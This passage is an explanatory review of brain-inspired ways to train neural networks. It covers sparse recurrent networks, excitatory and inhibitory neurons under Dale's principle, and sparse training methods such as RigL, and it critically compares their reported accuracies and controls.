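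There is one direct comparison on very small training sets, using MNIST. With one labelled example per class, the excitatory network from the March study by Inoue and colleagues reached 45% to 55% accuracy, ahead of backpropagation, while the Krotov-Hopfield rule reached 10% to 20%. But the backpropagation network had no negative weights, a restriction that had already lowered its accuracy by several points on the full training set. An unrestricted network would be a more useful control.

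A predictive coding network behaves like an ordinary feedforward network once trained, so a program can switch between backpropagation and predictive coding without changing the network. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) proposes using this for networks that must adapt to new conditions after their initial training.

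## Sparse recurrent networks with cortex-like excitatory and inhibitory neurons

Brain-like wiring can also help or hinder networks that learn by ordinary backpropagation. Neurons in the cortex connect sparsely, feed signals back to one another and have a fixed sign, either excitatory or inhibitory. In *Sparse connectivity enables efficient information processing in cortex-like artificial neural networks*, Rieke Fruengel and Marcel Oberlaender added these features to networks step by step. Their large sparse networks learned much faster than dense ones, and the gap was wider when neurons had fixed signs. Other groups have studied why fixed signs slow learning, and most have traced this to the starting weights.

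### The networks

Each network has one hidden layer, in which any neuron may connect to any other. The input and output connections are always dense. The recurrent connections are chosen at random at a set density, and the weights of missing connections stay at zero throughout training. A layer of 20,000 neurons has 400 million recurrent weights when dense and 40 million at a density of 0.1, or about 2,000 per neuron. This size and density are similar to those of a cortical column, a small block of cortex that Fruengel and Oberlaender describe as having 10,000 to 20,000 neurons and a connectivity of 10–30%.

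A recurrent network processes sequences, so each image is fed in one row at a time. An MNIST digit takes 28 steps of 28 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 32 steps of 96 numbers (32 pixels with three colour values each). After the last row, the output layer classifies the image from the activity of the hidden neurons. The third dataset, Sleep-EDF, contains recordings of electrical brain activity during sleep, which are already sequences. The network has to sort them into five sleep stages.

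The neurons are ReLU units unless stated otherwise. Training used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step size based on the recent size of its gradients. Most settings had ten runs with different random weights.

### What sparse connections gained

The table compares large networks at density 0.1 with dense networks of the same size (20,000 neurons on MNIST). In the last four rows, the score is the best test accuracy a network reached in up to 50 epochs of training. Choosing the best epoch by test accuracy slightly inflates every score.

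| Test | Sparse | Dense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, one epoch | 90.3% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one epoch | 29.7% | 17.4% |
| Sleep-EDF, one epoch | 50.7% | 10.3% |
| MNIST, 50 examples per class | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 examples per class | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| MNIST, all examples | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all examples | 54.9% | 42.1% |

On Sleep-EDF, the dense networks scored below the 20% that random guessing among five sleep stages would give, and their score was the same in every run. They had probably not begun to learn and gave the same answer for every recording.

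After short training, sparse networks also outperform dense ones with the same number of recurrent weights, so their early advantage holds under both standard controls. For a sparse layer of 20,000 neurons, the matching dense layer has about 6,300.

### Where the advantage disappears

On MNIST, the dense networks caught up with the sparse ones after about 80 epochs, so sparse connections saved training time without improving the final result. On CIFAR-10, the sparse networks reached a higher peak test accuracy, but they started to overfit after about 40 epochs and eventually did worse than the dense networks.

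Small networks did worse when sparse. With 500 neurons and 50 MNIST examples per class, the sparse network reached 57.0% accuracy and the dense one 66.0%. At that size, a density of 0.1 gives each neuron only about 50 recurrent inputs.

The small dense network has 250,000 recurrent weights and came within about four points of the 20,000-neuron sparse network, which has 160 times as many. The sparse network's score had a standard deviation of ten points between runs, so the two are hard to tell apart. The sparse network's 30-point lead is over a dense network that was far too big for 500 training examples. Someone who wanted to recognise digits from that many examples would gain little by using the large sparse network instead of the small dense one.

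The effect also needs recurrence. When Fruengel and Oberlaender arranged the neurons in two feedforward layers, density made very little difference to large networks and sparse connections usually hurt small ones. (Engineers who train sparse feedforward networks often let the connections move during training, which these networks could not do.)

The effect also disappeared when the ReLU units were replaced with tanh units, whose output is always between −1 and 1. Fruengel and Oberlaender suspected vanishing gradients, a known problem with tanh, but the average gradient in a large sparse network was about three times larger with tanh than with ReLU. They take the result as a sign that the benefit depends on a threshold like a real neuron's.

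### A possible cause in the training settings

A less biological explanation is also consistent with these results. Networks of every size and density started with weights between −0.001 and 0.001 and trained with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first steps change each weight by roughly the learning rate, so one step can be as large as the largest starting weight. If all the weights into a neuron move in the same direction, one step shifts their sum by about 20 in a dense network of 20,000 neurons and by about 2 in a sparse one.

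A recurrent network applies its weights again at every row of the image, so this overshoot compounds. In a feedforward network it happens only once, and tanh units limit the damage because their output cannot exceed 1. A dense network of 500 neurons would shift by only 0.5, which may be why small dense networks trained well. If this explanation is right, the learning rate was too large for the large dense networks, and a smaller one would have closed some of the gap. The study used a single learning rate, so its results cannot separate this effect from a real benefit of sparse wiring.

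### Activity spread over more neurons

Fruengel and Oberlaender attribute the advantage to how the networks represent their inputs. In networks of 10,000 neurons trained for one epoch on MNIST, an image activated 11.2% of the hidden neurons when the network was sparsely connected and 3.0% when it was densely connected. The active neurons in the dense network had larger outputs.

Pairs of neurons in the sparse network also shared more information about the images, with an average mutual information of 0.019 compared with 0.005. Fruengel and Oberlaender interpret this as a form of consensus, in which many neurons each contribute a little. Part of the difference may come from activity levels alone, since a neuron that is almost always silent can have little mutual information with any other.

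If many neurons contribute, losing some should matter less. To test this, Fruengel and Oberlaender silenced a random share of the hidden neurons' outputs to the classifier. With half silent, accuracy went from 91.1% to 90.9% in the sparse network and from 81.4% to 76.3% in the dense one. With 90% silent, the sparse network lost 3.1 points and the dense one 33.3. This is roughly as expected, since the sparse network still has about 112 active neurons per image and the dense one only about 30. After ten epochs of training, the dense networks did better with mild silencing but still did worse when most neurons were silent.

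The silencing test is good evidence that the sparse networks are more robust to damage, but it does not show that spreading the activity made them learn faster. Steadier training could have caused both the spread of activity and the faster learning, and no experiment tested whether spreading a dense network's activity makes it learn faster.

### Fixed signs bring the dense networks to a halt

During training, positive weights often turned negative, and negative ones tended to become more negative. Neurons then received more inhibition, which silenced most of them for any given image. Dale's principle rules out such sign changes in real neurons.

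This restriction removes most of the possible sign patterns. A network of 10 neurons has 100 recurrent weights, so free signs allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, while one sign per neuron allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But lost capacity does not seem to be the main reason for poor learning. Haber and Schneidman found in *The computational and learning benefits of Daleian neural networks* that recurrent networks with one sign per neuron could closely approximate unrestricted ones and were more robust to noise in their synapses.

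Fruengel and Oberlaender fixed the signs of the weights in their recurrent networks and made 11.5% of the neurons inhibitory, as in somatosensory cortex. Excitatory and inhibitory weights started equally strong. If an update would have flipped a weight's sign, the program set the weight to zero.

Dense networks of 10,000 neurons then stayed near chance on MNIST for tens of epochs before their accuracy rose. The delay was longer in larger networks. At density 0.1 there was no delay at any size tested, and the networks learned almost as efficiently as networks with free signs.

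The dense networks started with large activity that was highly correlated across neurons. Their gradients became very small after the first epoch, which suggests that the networks were stuck on a plateau where no small change in the weights helped much.

The published settings show how the activity could get so large. The starting weights have an average size of 0.0005. In a dense network of 10,000 neurons, 88.5% of a neuron's inputs are excitatory and 11.5% inhibitory, so its weights add up to about

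10,000 × 0.0005 × (0.885 − 0.115) = 3.85

If every neuron in the dense network has an activity of 1, each receives an input of 3.85 from the others at the next step. At that rate, activity would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁵ over the 27 steps between the first and last rows of a digit. At density 0.1 the input is 0.385, so activity started by one row fades. The input passes 1 at about 2,600 neurons in a dense network and at about 26,000 at density 0.1. This fits the finding that only the dense networks had a delay, and that it grew with their size.

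Three further experiments point to the starting balance:

- With equal numbers of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, the sum is zero on average, and networks of every density started learning at once.
- With 11.5% inhibitory neurons whose starting weights were ten times stronger, the sum for the dense network is about −1.3, and the delay also disappeared.
- Some networks began with 90% of their weights at zero but could then change all of them. They started without a delay but soon slowed down and took longer to reach their best accuracy, as denser networks did.

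Sparse wiring fixed a problem that stronger inhibition fixed just as well. The slowdown in the last experiment could mean that staying sparse has a separate benefit, but the step-size problem would also cause it once the missing connections started to grow.

### Inhibition as a separate step

Earlier researchers met the same difficulty in networks much smaller than a cortical column. Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to live with Dale's principle*, took their solution from inhibitory neurons that receive the same input as the excitatory neurons and quickly cancel part of it. They called the resulting networks Dale's ANNs, or DANNs, and replaced each ordinary weight matrix W with three matrices that contain no negative numbers:

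W = W_EE − W_EI W_IE

W_EE holds the direct connections between excitatory neurons. W_IE carries their activity to a set of inhibitory neurons, and W_EI carries the inhibition back to the excitatory neurons. For example, if one excitatory neuron has a direct weight of 0.3 onto another, and also drives an inhibitory neuron with a weight of 0.8 that inhibits the target with a weight of 0.5, its total effect on the target is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1. The effect of one excitatory neuron on another can therefore have either sign, as in an ordinary network, even though each neuron's own outputs are all excitatory or all inhibitory.

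The starting weights make the inhibition work like normalisation, a standard technique that keeps the activity in a layer centred and on a similar scale. In a later paper's version for recurrent networks, inhibition initially subtracts the average of each neuron's outgoing weights from each of them. A neuron with direct weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 has an average of 0.3, so its total effects are −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. These add up to zero, so a general rise in activity no longer causes a further rise.

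Inhibitory weights also need differently scaled updates. Cornford and colleagues derived the scaling from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a parameter alters the network's output. The scaling probably matters partly because a single inhibitory neuron can affect a whole layer, so the usual update can be too large for its weights.

With both changes, the networks learned as well as standard ones, recovering all the accuracy lost to Dale's principle, but they needed some extra weights and a particular circuit. The inhibitory neurons act within the same time step and do not inhibit one another, so they resemble one fast type of inhibitory cell more than the other types found in cortex.

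### How the weight matrix stretches activity

The success of DANNs left open whether the ordinary approach fails because signs are fixed during learning or because the weights start out badly. Li, Cornford and colleagues, in *Learning better with Dale's Law*, separated the two in 2023. They compared standard recurrent networks, recurrent DANNs and networks with a simple split into excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The four tasks were:

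- adding two marked numbers in a sequence
- reading MNIST digits row by row
- predicting the next word in newspaper text
- identifying an object several steps after seeing it.

The simple split did worse than the other two designs on all four tasks and varied more between runs, while DANNs matched standard networks.

Li and colleagues trace the difference to the singular values of the recurrent weight matrix at the start of training. Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix scales activity along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Because a recurrent network applies the same matrix many times, directions with large values can make activity and gradients explode, and directions with small values can make them vanish. The singular values formed a single cluster in standard networks and DANNs, but with the simple split they were widely scattered and some were very large.

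Li and colleagues made inhibitory weights stronger to compensate for their small number, so the split networks started with balanced weights, unlike those of Fruengel and Oberlaender. They also scaled the weight matrix so that its largest eigenvalue had a fixed size. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a pattern without changing its shape. Limiting the eigenvalues is a common way to keep a network stable, but it does not limit the singular values.

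A network of four neurons shows why. Neurons 1 and 2 connect to every neuron with a weight of +0.5, and neurons 3 and 4 with a weight of −0.5. If all four have an activity of 1, excitation and inhibition cancel and the next activity is zero. If only neurons 1 and 2 have an activity of 1 and the others are silent, all four receive 1, so the total activity doubles, then falls to zero one step later. Every eigenvalue of the weight matrix is zero, yet its largest singular value is 2. With thousands of neurons, such a burst can be very large.

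#### Swapping the singular values

Li and colleagues then swapped singular values between networks. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. They gave a standard network the Σ of a split network and the reverse, and they switched the sign restriction on and off during learning. These are the effects on test error for MNIST digits, with the spread between runs:

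| Change | Difference in test error |
| --- | --- |
| Split network compared with standard network | 2.3 ± 0.6 points |
| Sign restriction during learning, standard network | 0.7 ± 0.3 points |
| Sign restriction during learning, split network | 1 ± 1 points |
| Singular values swapped, standard network | 1.5 ± 0.3 points |
| Singular values swapped, split network | 2 ± 1 points |

Starting with better singular values therefore recovers most of the lost accuracy, and letting weights change sign recovers less. The numbers for the split network are uncertain because their spread is at least half as large as the effect. The swap did not noticeably change the average balance of excitation and inhibition, so balance alone does not explain the gain. In a test across many starting scales, the split network never matched the best standard network.

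To predict performance before training, Li and colleagues measure how evenly the N singular values σᵢ share their total:

H = −(1/log N) × (sum over i of sᵢ log sᵢ), where sᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_N)

H is higher when the singular values are more equal. It is 1 for four equal values and about 0.12 for values of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Across networks that varied in size and share of inhibitory neurons, those with higher H tended to have lower test error. Split networks did better when they were larger and when their excitatory and inhibitory neurons were more equal in number, and a small balanced network could outperform a larger, less balanced one. DANNs kept H at about 0.95 even with a single inhibitory neuron.

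The effect of size seems to contradict Fruengel and Oberlaender, whose dense fixed-sign networks got worse as they grew. The starting weights explain the difference. Li and colleagues set them according to network size and kept excitation and inhibition in balance, so extra neurons mostly added directions with small singular values, which activity could move into. Fruengel and Oberlaender kept the size of the weights fixed as the network grew, so every extra neuron added to the surplus of excitation.

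### Dale's backpropagation

The papers so far change the circuit or the starting weights. Balwani, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Biologically Constrained RNNs via Dale's Backprop and Topologically-Informed Pruning*, later published in *Science Advances*, concentrate on the update. Dale's backpropagation has two steps:

1. It computes the ordinary backpropagation update.
2. It sets to zero any weight that now has the wrong sign for its neuron.

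If an excitatory neuron's weight of 0.02 should change by −0.05, it is set to 0 instead of −0.03. The resulting weights are the closest to those from ordinary backpropagation that still have the permitted signs. The other two studies of networks with fixed signs, by Fruengel and Oberlaender and by Li and colleagues, used the same clipping rule. The mathematical analysis and the combination with a method for making the trained network sparse are new.

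The analysis gives a guarantee about speed. It assumes that the best possible weights already have the required signs and that the loss has certain smoothness properties, summarised by two constants L and μ. The number of steps needed to shrink the excess loss by a factor F is then at most about

log F / log(L/(L − μ))

If μ is a tenth of L, a hundredfold reduction takes 44 steps, and ordinary gradient descent has the same guarantee. But this result depends mostly on the assumption about signs, because if the best weights obey Dale's principle, the restriction cannot make the final solution worse.

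Without that assumption, Balwani and colleagues can still bound how far the restricted weights drift from the unrestricted ones, but the bound grows exponentially with training, in proportion to (1 + ηL)ⁱ − 1 after i steps with learning rate η. If ηL is 0.1, this factor is about 13,800 after 100 steps, so the bound is too loose to be of much use for a network trained for a realistic time.

#### Matching ordinary backpropagation

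The experiments used recurrent networks of 128 neurons, 102 excitatory and 26 inhibitory. The networks had to remember the sign of the latest input pulse, reconstruct two waves at once, and read MNIST digits row by row. Over five runs per task, Dale's backpropagation matched ordinary backpropagation on all three and sometimes learned faster. Balwani and colleagues suggest that fixed signs leave a smaller space to search.

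The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the networks, including the one trained by ordinary backpropagation, began with the same weights. The backpropagation network therefore started with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, though its weights could change sign during training. According to Li and colleagues, starting this way does more harm than the sign restriction itself, so the comparison leaves out the larger part of the harm. A control with standard starting weights would show how much accuracy the method recovers.

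The starting weights are also far from balanced. Their sizes are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/√128, so the weights into one neuron add up to about 3.4, close to the 3.85 that stalled the large dense networks of Fruengel and Oberlaender. Dale's backpropagation probably still works because it allows tanh units, whose output is bounded. An older method, which Balwani and colleagues call rectified backpropagation, requires units without negative outputs. Networks trained with it learned more slowly and did worse, especially on the digits, which they attribute to exploding gradients and neurons that stopped responding.

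#### Sparse connections after training

Balwani and colleagues make the network sparse only after training it. They keep each weight with a probability proportional to its size. If they want to keep 10% of the connections, an average weight has a 10% chance of being kept, one twice as large has a 20% chance, and one half as large has a 5% chance. They then retrain the network with only the remaining connections, for about half as many epochs as before.

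Networks with 90% of their weights removed eventually came close to the accuracy of the dense originals. Networks that lost the same number of weights at random reached a similar accuracy, but they started from a higher error and recovered more slowly. The choice of connections mattered mainly for speed, as sparse wiring did in the MNIST tests. This approach loses the savings of sparse training because the first stage trains all the connections. It suits Balwani and colleagues, who wanted to fit recordings from mouse visual cortex with a model that has realistic connections between cell types.

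### Letting each neuron choose its sign

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute the earlier problems to signs that were fixed before training and starting weights that were too large. Their network, EISep, is the newest design, and it gives up the biological constraint of signs fixed from the start to make the rest of the biology work better. Each neuron has two adjustable scores, one for being excitatory and one for being inhibitory. During training, random noise lets the neuron try both signs, and a small penalty pushes it towards one of them. After training, the sign with the higher score applies to all the neuron's outgoing weights. The starting weights come from a normal distribution with the negative values set to zero, so about half the connections begin at zero.

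Wang and colleagues trained the networks on 20 short tasks like those psychologists use to study memory and decisions. EISep matched an ordinary recurrent network and did better than earlier designs that obey Dale's principle, including DANNs. That comparison used a learning rate of 0.01, which was the best rate for EISep but twice the best rate for the ordinary network. EISep did worse at low learning rates than at high ones, so part of its advantage is that it tolerates larger steps.

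EISep showed a clearer benefit when the data kept changing. In a continual learning test, Wang and colleagues trained each network on four tasks in turn over ten rounds. Two tasks required choosing the stronger of two signals, and two required choosing the weaker. The ordinary network quickly forgot the earlier tasks at both learning rates they tried, while EISep retained more of them.

One possible reason is that EISep's gradients for tasks with opposite rules were almost perpendicular, so learning one task barely disturbed the other. The ordinary network's gradients did not differ in this way between similar and opposite tasks. EISep also earned higher rewards in two simulated control problems, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot run.

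Wang and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which mattered. Fixing the signs from the start, or using the starting weights of earlier designs, lowered performance slightly on the 20 tasks and severely in the spacecraft landing, the only control problem on which they tested these variants. Giving an ordinary network EISep's starting weights did not reproduce the benefit. In another variant, each connection could have its own sign instead of sharing one with the rest of its neuron's connections. This variant could represent everything EISep could and more, but did worse on all the tests. This is the best evidence among these studies that having one sign per neuron can help a network learn, rather than just do no harm.

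EISep's advantage over an ordinary network was much smaller on image and algorithm tasks, where ordinary training is already stable, although it still beat most earlier fixed-sign designs on digits read row by row. Wang and colleagues think the restrictions steady training but reduce what the network can represent, so they help mainly when gradients are noisy or tasks interfere with each other.

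## Sparse training of feedforward networks and language models

In the cortex-like networks, sparse wiring helped large recurrent layers but usually hurt feedforward ones. Image classifiers and transformers are mostly feedforward, and engineers have been removing connections from such networks since the late 1980s, mainly to save memory and computing time. Sparse networks can now match dense ones on images if their connections can move during training, but dense language models still usually outperform sparse ones.

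Papers in this field tend to report sparsity, the fraction of connections that are missing, so a "90% sparse" network has a density of 0.1. The densities below follow the convention used so far.

### Three ways to make a network sparse

- Pruning starts from a dense network. The program removes the weights closest to zero and trains the rest further. Early versions worked in rounds, and removing 20% of the remaining weights each time takes ten rounds to reach a density of about 0.1. Gradual pruning does the same within a single training run. Either way, the dense network has to fit in memory, and the early part of training costs as much as ordinary training.
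- Static sparse training fixes the pattern before training starts and only ever adjusts those connections. Fruengel and Oberlaender trained their recurrent networks this way.
- Dynamic sparse training also starts sparse, but at intervals it drops some connections and grows the same number elsewhere. Its designers often compare it to the brain, where synapses keep forming and disappearing.

The last two keep the number of weights low throughout training, so in principle they can train networks that would be too large to train with dense weights.

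### Why a fixed pattern trains badly

A fixed random wiring pattern works well in the fly's mushroom body, where the connections into the large layer hardly change with learning, but much less well when all the weights have to change. *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) investigated why, using ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet.

They began with gradual pruning, which lost almost no accuracy at a density of 0.2 and still reached 69% at 0.02. They then trained a network that had, from the start, only the connections that pruning had kept. This network was clearly less accurate than the pruned one, whether its weights began at their original random values or at new ones. The pattern of connections cannot explain the gap, because the pruned network has the same pattern and does well, so the gap is optimisation error in the terms used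 earlier.

The sparse networks might have done worse because they started from a bad point. To test this, Evci and colleagues set the same weights to zero at the start but then let every weight train. Even when only 2% of the weights started out nonzero, these networks reached about 76% accuracy, the same as ordinary dense ones, so the harm comes from keeping the network sparse during training.

They also measured the loss at points (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ between pairs of networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1. The loss fell all the way from a random sparse starting point to the pruned solution, so there was a downhill route that training had not followed. The loss rose to about the level of an untrained network between the poor solution that sparse training had reached and the pruned one.

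Evci and colleagues also searched for curved routes. They found none without a barrier when the curve could use only the permitted connections, but found a nearly steady descent every time when it could pass through networks with all the connections. A more complicated sparse route may exist, but the result suggests that a network stuck at a poor solution needs additional connections to escape.

### The drop-and-regrow loop

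Dynamic sparse training supplies such connections a few at a time. The best-known method, RigL, comes from Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a density for each layer and place that many connections at random.
2. Train for 100 steps, updating only the connections that exist.
3. In each layer, drop a fraction f of the connections, taking those with weights closest to zero.
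4. For one batch of examples, compute the gradient for every missing connection, which gives how fast the loss would change if that weight moved away from zero. Add the connections with the largest gradients, as many as were dropped.
5. Start the new weights at zero, so that adding them does not disturb the network's output.
6. Return to step 2. After about three quarters of training, stop changing the pattern and only train the weights.

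The fraction f shrinks over time:

f = (α/2) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the current step, T is the last step at which the pattern may change, and α is usually 0.3. At that value, a layer with 100,000 connections replaces 30,000 at first, 15,000 halfway to T, and none at T.

Step 4 needs gradients for connections that do not exist, which takes as much computation as a dense training step. At a density of 0.1, a dense step does about ten times the arithmetic of a sparse one, but it happens only once every 100 steps, so it adds less than a tenth to the total. An older method, Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), avoids this computation by regrowing connections at random.

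The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for ResNet-50. The full dense network reaches 76.8%.

| Method | Density 0.2 | Density 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed random pattern | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Smaller dense network, equal weights | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| SET | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| Smaller dense network, trained 5 times longer | 73.9% | 71.3% |
| RigL, trained 5 times longer | 76.6% | 75.7% |
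| Gradual pruning, trained 1.5 times longer | 76.5% | 75.2% |

The fixed pattern performs worse than both standard controls, the full dense network and a smaller dense network with the same number of weights. RigL beats the smaller network by two to three points but needs longer training to come near the full one. At a density of 0.1, training RigL for five times as long still takes only about half the arithmetic of ordinary dense training. At 0.2 it takes 14% more, so it saves no arithmetic, at least during training.

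Evci and colleagues also started RigL from the poor solution reached by training with a fixed pattern of connections. RigL escaped that solution, while further training with the same pattern did not.

The most favourable result for sparse wiring came from MobileNet-v1, a compact image network. Making it 1.98 times as wide and keeping a quarter of the connections leaves the number of weights almost unchanged (1.98² × 0.25 = 0.98). The wide sparse version reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for the dense one. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the sparse run is labelled as five times longer than usual and the dense one is not. On a recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time, RigL beat the other sparse training methods but did not match pruning.

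#### An independent check

Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021), in *[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery*, rewrote the method from scratch and tested it on smaller problems. These are their accuracies at a density of 0.1:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed random pattern | 89.1% | 69.7% |
| Smaller dense network | 89.0% | 70.8% |
| SET | 91.3% | 71.4% |
| RigL | 91.7% | 71.8% |
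| Gradual pruning | 92.6% | 73.1% |
| Full dense network | 93.4% | 74.7% |

The ranking is nearly the same as on ImageNet. Sundar and Dwaraknath tuned RigL's two extra settings, α and the interval between changes, separately for each of six combinations of density and starting pattern. This gained at most 0.4 points, so RigL's lead does not depend on careful tuning.

Moving connections during training raised accuracy by about two points here, and choosing the new ones by gradient instead of at random added only another 0.4. On ImageNet, choosing by gradient added about two points. Random regrowth can also be unreliable. In one set of longer runs on CIFAR-10, SET, which regrows connections at random, averaged 83.3% with a standard deviation of 15 points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

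None of these experiments saved computing time, because the program stored every weight and used a mask to hold the missing ones at zero. The savings that Sundar and Dwaraknath report, like those in the original paper, are calculated from the amount of arithmetic that ideal hardware would do.

### Regrowing connections from the wiring diagram

Recent brain-inspired methods mostly keep this loop but choose the connections differently. *Epitopological Learning and Cannistraci-Hebb Network Shape Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes Cannistraci-Hebb training, which regrows connections without gradients. It starts from the Hebbian idea that neurons active together become connected. Neurons in a group with many internal links and few links to the rest of the network tend to be active together, so a link missing inside the group is a good candidate for regrowth.

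In the current version, the program scores a missing link between neurons u and v by looking at every neuron on a path of three links from u to v. For each one it counts the links to other neurons on such paths (internal) and the links to all other neurons (external), adds one to each count and divides:

score(u, v) = sum of (internal + 1)/(external + 1)

A neuron with three internal links and one external link contributes 4/2 = 2, while a neuron with one internal link and three external links contributes 2/4 = 0.5. The score depends only on the wiring diagram, not on activity or weights, so its link to Hebbian learning is loose. Backpropagation still trains the weights.

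The original method always added the links with the highest scores, so it tended to regrow links it had just dropped, and the pattern of connections stopped changing. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs*, instead choose links at random, with higher-scoring links more likely to be chosen. They also replace the scoring formula with one that a GPU can compute quickly. A second variant starts at a density of 0.5 and removes links during training.

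#### Images

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a multilayer perceptron, a plain feedforward network without convolutions, trained at a density of 0.01 in every layer except the last. Results are averages of three runs.

| Network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Dense | 62.85% |
| SET | 62.70% |
| RigL | 63.90% |
| Original Cannistraci-Hebb training | 59.10% |
| New version, constant density | 69.97% |
| Best method that starts at density 0.5 | 71.29% |

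The paper's 11% improvement is relative to the dense network's score, and the absolute difference is 7.1 points. The method also outperforms other sparse methods at the same density. However, the dense network is a weak baseline because it has about a hundred times as many weights with which to memorise 50,000 images, and the paper doesn't include a small dense network with the same number of weights as the sparse one. The convolutional networks in the RigL replication scored above 93% on the same images.

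Zhang and colleagues kept several settings the same in all their experiments but varied the rule for removing links. Removing the links with the smallest weights worked better on two sets of handwritten characters, while a rule that compares each weight with others at the same neurons worked much better on clothing images. Someone using the method on new data would have to try both rules.

#### Translation and language modelling

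They next thinned transformers that translate between English and German. BLEU scores measure the overlap with human translations, and higher is better. At a density of 0.05, the versions compare like this:

| Collection | Dense | Constant density | Starts at 0.5, then thins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi30k | 31.38 | 28.94 | 32.03 |
| IWSLT14 | 24.48 | 21.15 | 24.51 |
| WMT17 | 25.22 | 20.94 | 23.73 |

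Training with only 5% of the connections throughout lost 2.4 to 4.3 points. Only the version that started with half its connections kept up, and even it fell short on WMT17, by far the largest dataset. Starting denser makes the method partly a form of pruning and gives up some of the savings that sparse training is meant to provide.

For language modelling they used the LLaMA design at three sizes and measured perplexity, which is lower for a better model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely next tokens, the pieces into which a program splits text. These figures are for the version that thins during training:

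| Parameters | Dense | Density 0.3 | Density 0.2 | Density 0.1 | Density 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 million | 26.56 | 27.62 | 29.00 | 31.42 | 35.10 |
| 130 million | 19.27 | 19.85 | 20.70 | 22.51 | 25.07 |

The dense model did better than the sparse versions at every density, except in the one-billion-parameter comparison, where Zhang and colleagues tested only a density of 0.3. There the constant-density version scored 14.53, slightly better than the dense model's 14.62 (lower is better), and the thinning version scored 15.41. Zhang and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs, so the evidence shows only that the constant-density and dense models perform about equally at a density of 0.3.

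RigL did very badly here, with a perplexity of 149 on the largest model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the 16-bit numbers used in training, which make the gradients too imprecise for choosing new connections. RigL improved a lot with 32-bit numbers but remained behind. A rule that ignores gradients has a practical advantage in low-precision training, whether or not it resembles a brain.

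### Wiring by groups and by maps

Other schemes take their starting pattern from the visual system. Konstantaropoulos, Smyrnakis and Papadopouli (2025), in *Neuro-inspired Ensemble-to-Ensemble Communication Primitives for Sparse and Efficient ANNs*, followed recordings from mouse visual cortex in which groups of neurons that fire together seem to drive neurons in the next layer of cortex. Their G2GNet splits each layer into eight groups. A neuron connects to everything in the matching group of the next layer and to 15% of the neurons in the other seven groups, which gives a density of

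(1 + 0.15 × 7)/8 = 0.256

The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and a small convolutional layer prepares the image for it. All networks trained for 20 epochs.

| Network | Weights | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, equal weights | 0.81 million | 90.2% | 68.4% | 38.7% |
| Dense, equal neurons | 3.15 million | 90.9% | 71.5% | 40.8% |
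| Random sparse | 0.81 million | 89.2% | 69.8% | 40.7% |
| G2GNet | 0.81 million | 91.14% | 71.5% | 42.2% |

This study has all the right controls, and G2GNet does well against each of them. Adding drop-and-regrow raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 72.7% at best, which is 4.3 points above a smaller dense network with the same number of weights but only 1.2 points above a dense network of the same width. The headline gain of "up to 4.3%" could mislead because it is relative to the smaller network, while the 75% sparsity claimed beside it is relative to the wider one.

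Konstantaropoulos and colleagues chose the group wiring and the rewiring schedule by trying many values on CIFAR-10, one of the benchmarks they report results on. They describe no similar search for the dense networks.

When they assigned neurons to groups at random, accuracy fell to the level of random sparse wiring. The groups helped because each one handled neighbouring parts of the image, at least in some layers. Their Hebbian rewiring rule, which grows links between neurons with similar activity, gained little over random rewiring on CIFAR-10. Dropping and growing links at random gave 72.5% accuracy, as did using the Hebbian rule for both. On CIFAR-100 the Hebbian rule reached 42.7%, compared with 41.8% for random rewiring and 42.2% for a network that never rewired.

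*Topographical sparse mapping* (2026), from the University of Surrey, changes only the connections from the input to the first layer of a multilayer perceptron. It arranges them as a map, much as the eye's receptors converge on later neurons, and their number depends only on the number of input features. With one connection for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, a first layer of 1,000 neurons would have 3,072 weights instead of about three million. An enhanced version also prunes connections during training. The paper reports better accuracy than several leading sparse training methods, and faster convergence and higher final accuracy than unstructured pruning.

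The university's announcement, *Brain-inspired AI could cut energy use and boost performance*, went further and mentioned ChatGPT, although the mapping has so far covered only an input layer. PsyPost's *The secret to sustainable AI may have been in our brains all along* describes language models as something the team is still exploring. Technology Networks' *Brain inspired AI could boost performance while cutting energy use*, a republished version of the release, gives the method's energy use as less than 1% of that of a conventional AI system. A network with under 1% of the weights needs about that share of the multiplications, but ordinary chips do not save energy or time in the same proportion.

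### Language models with one weight in a thousand

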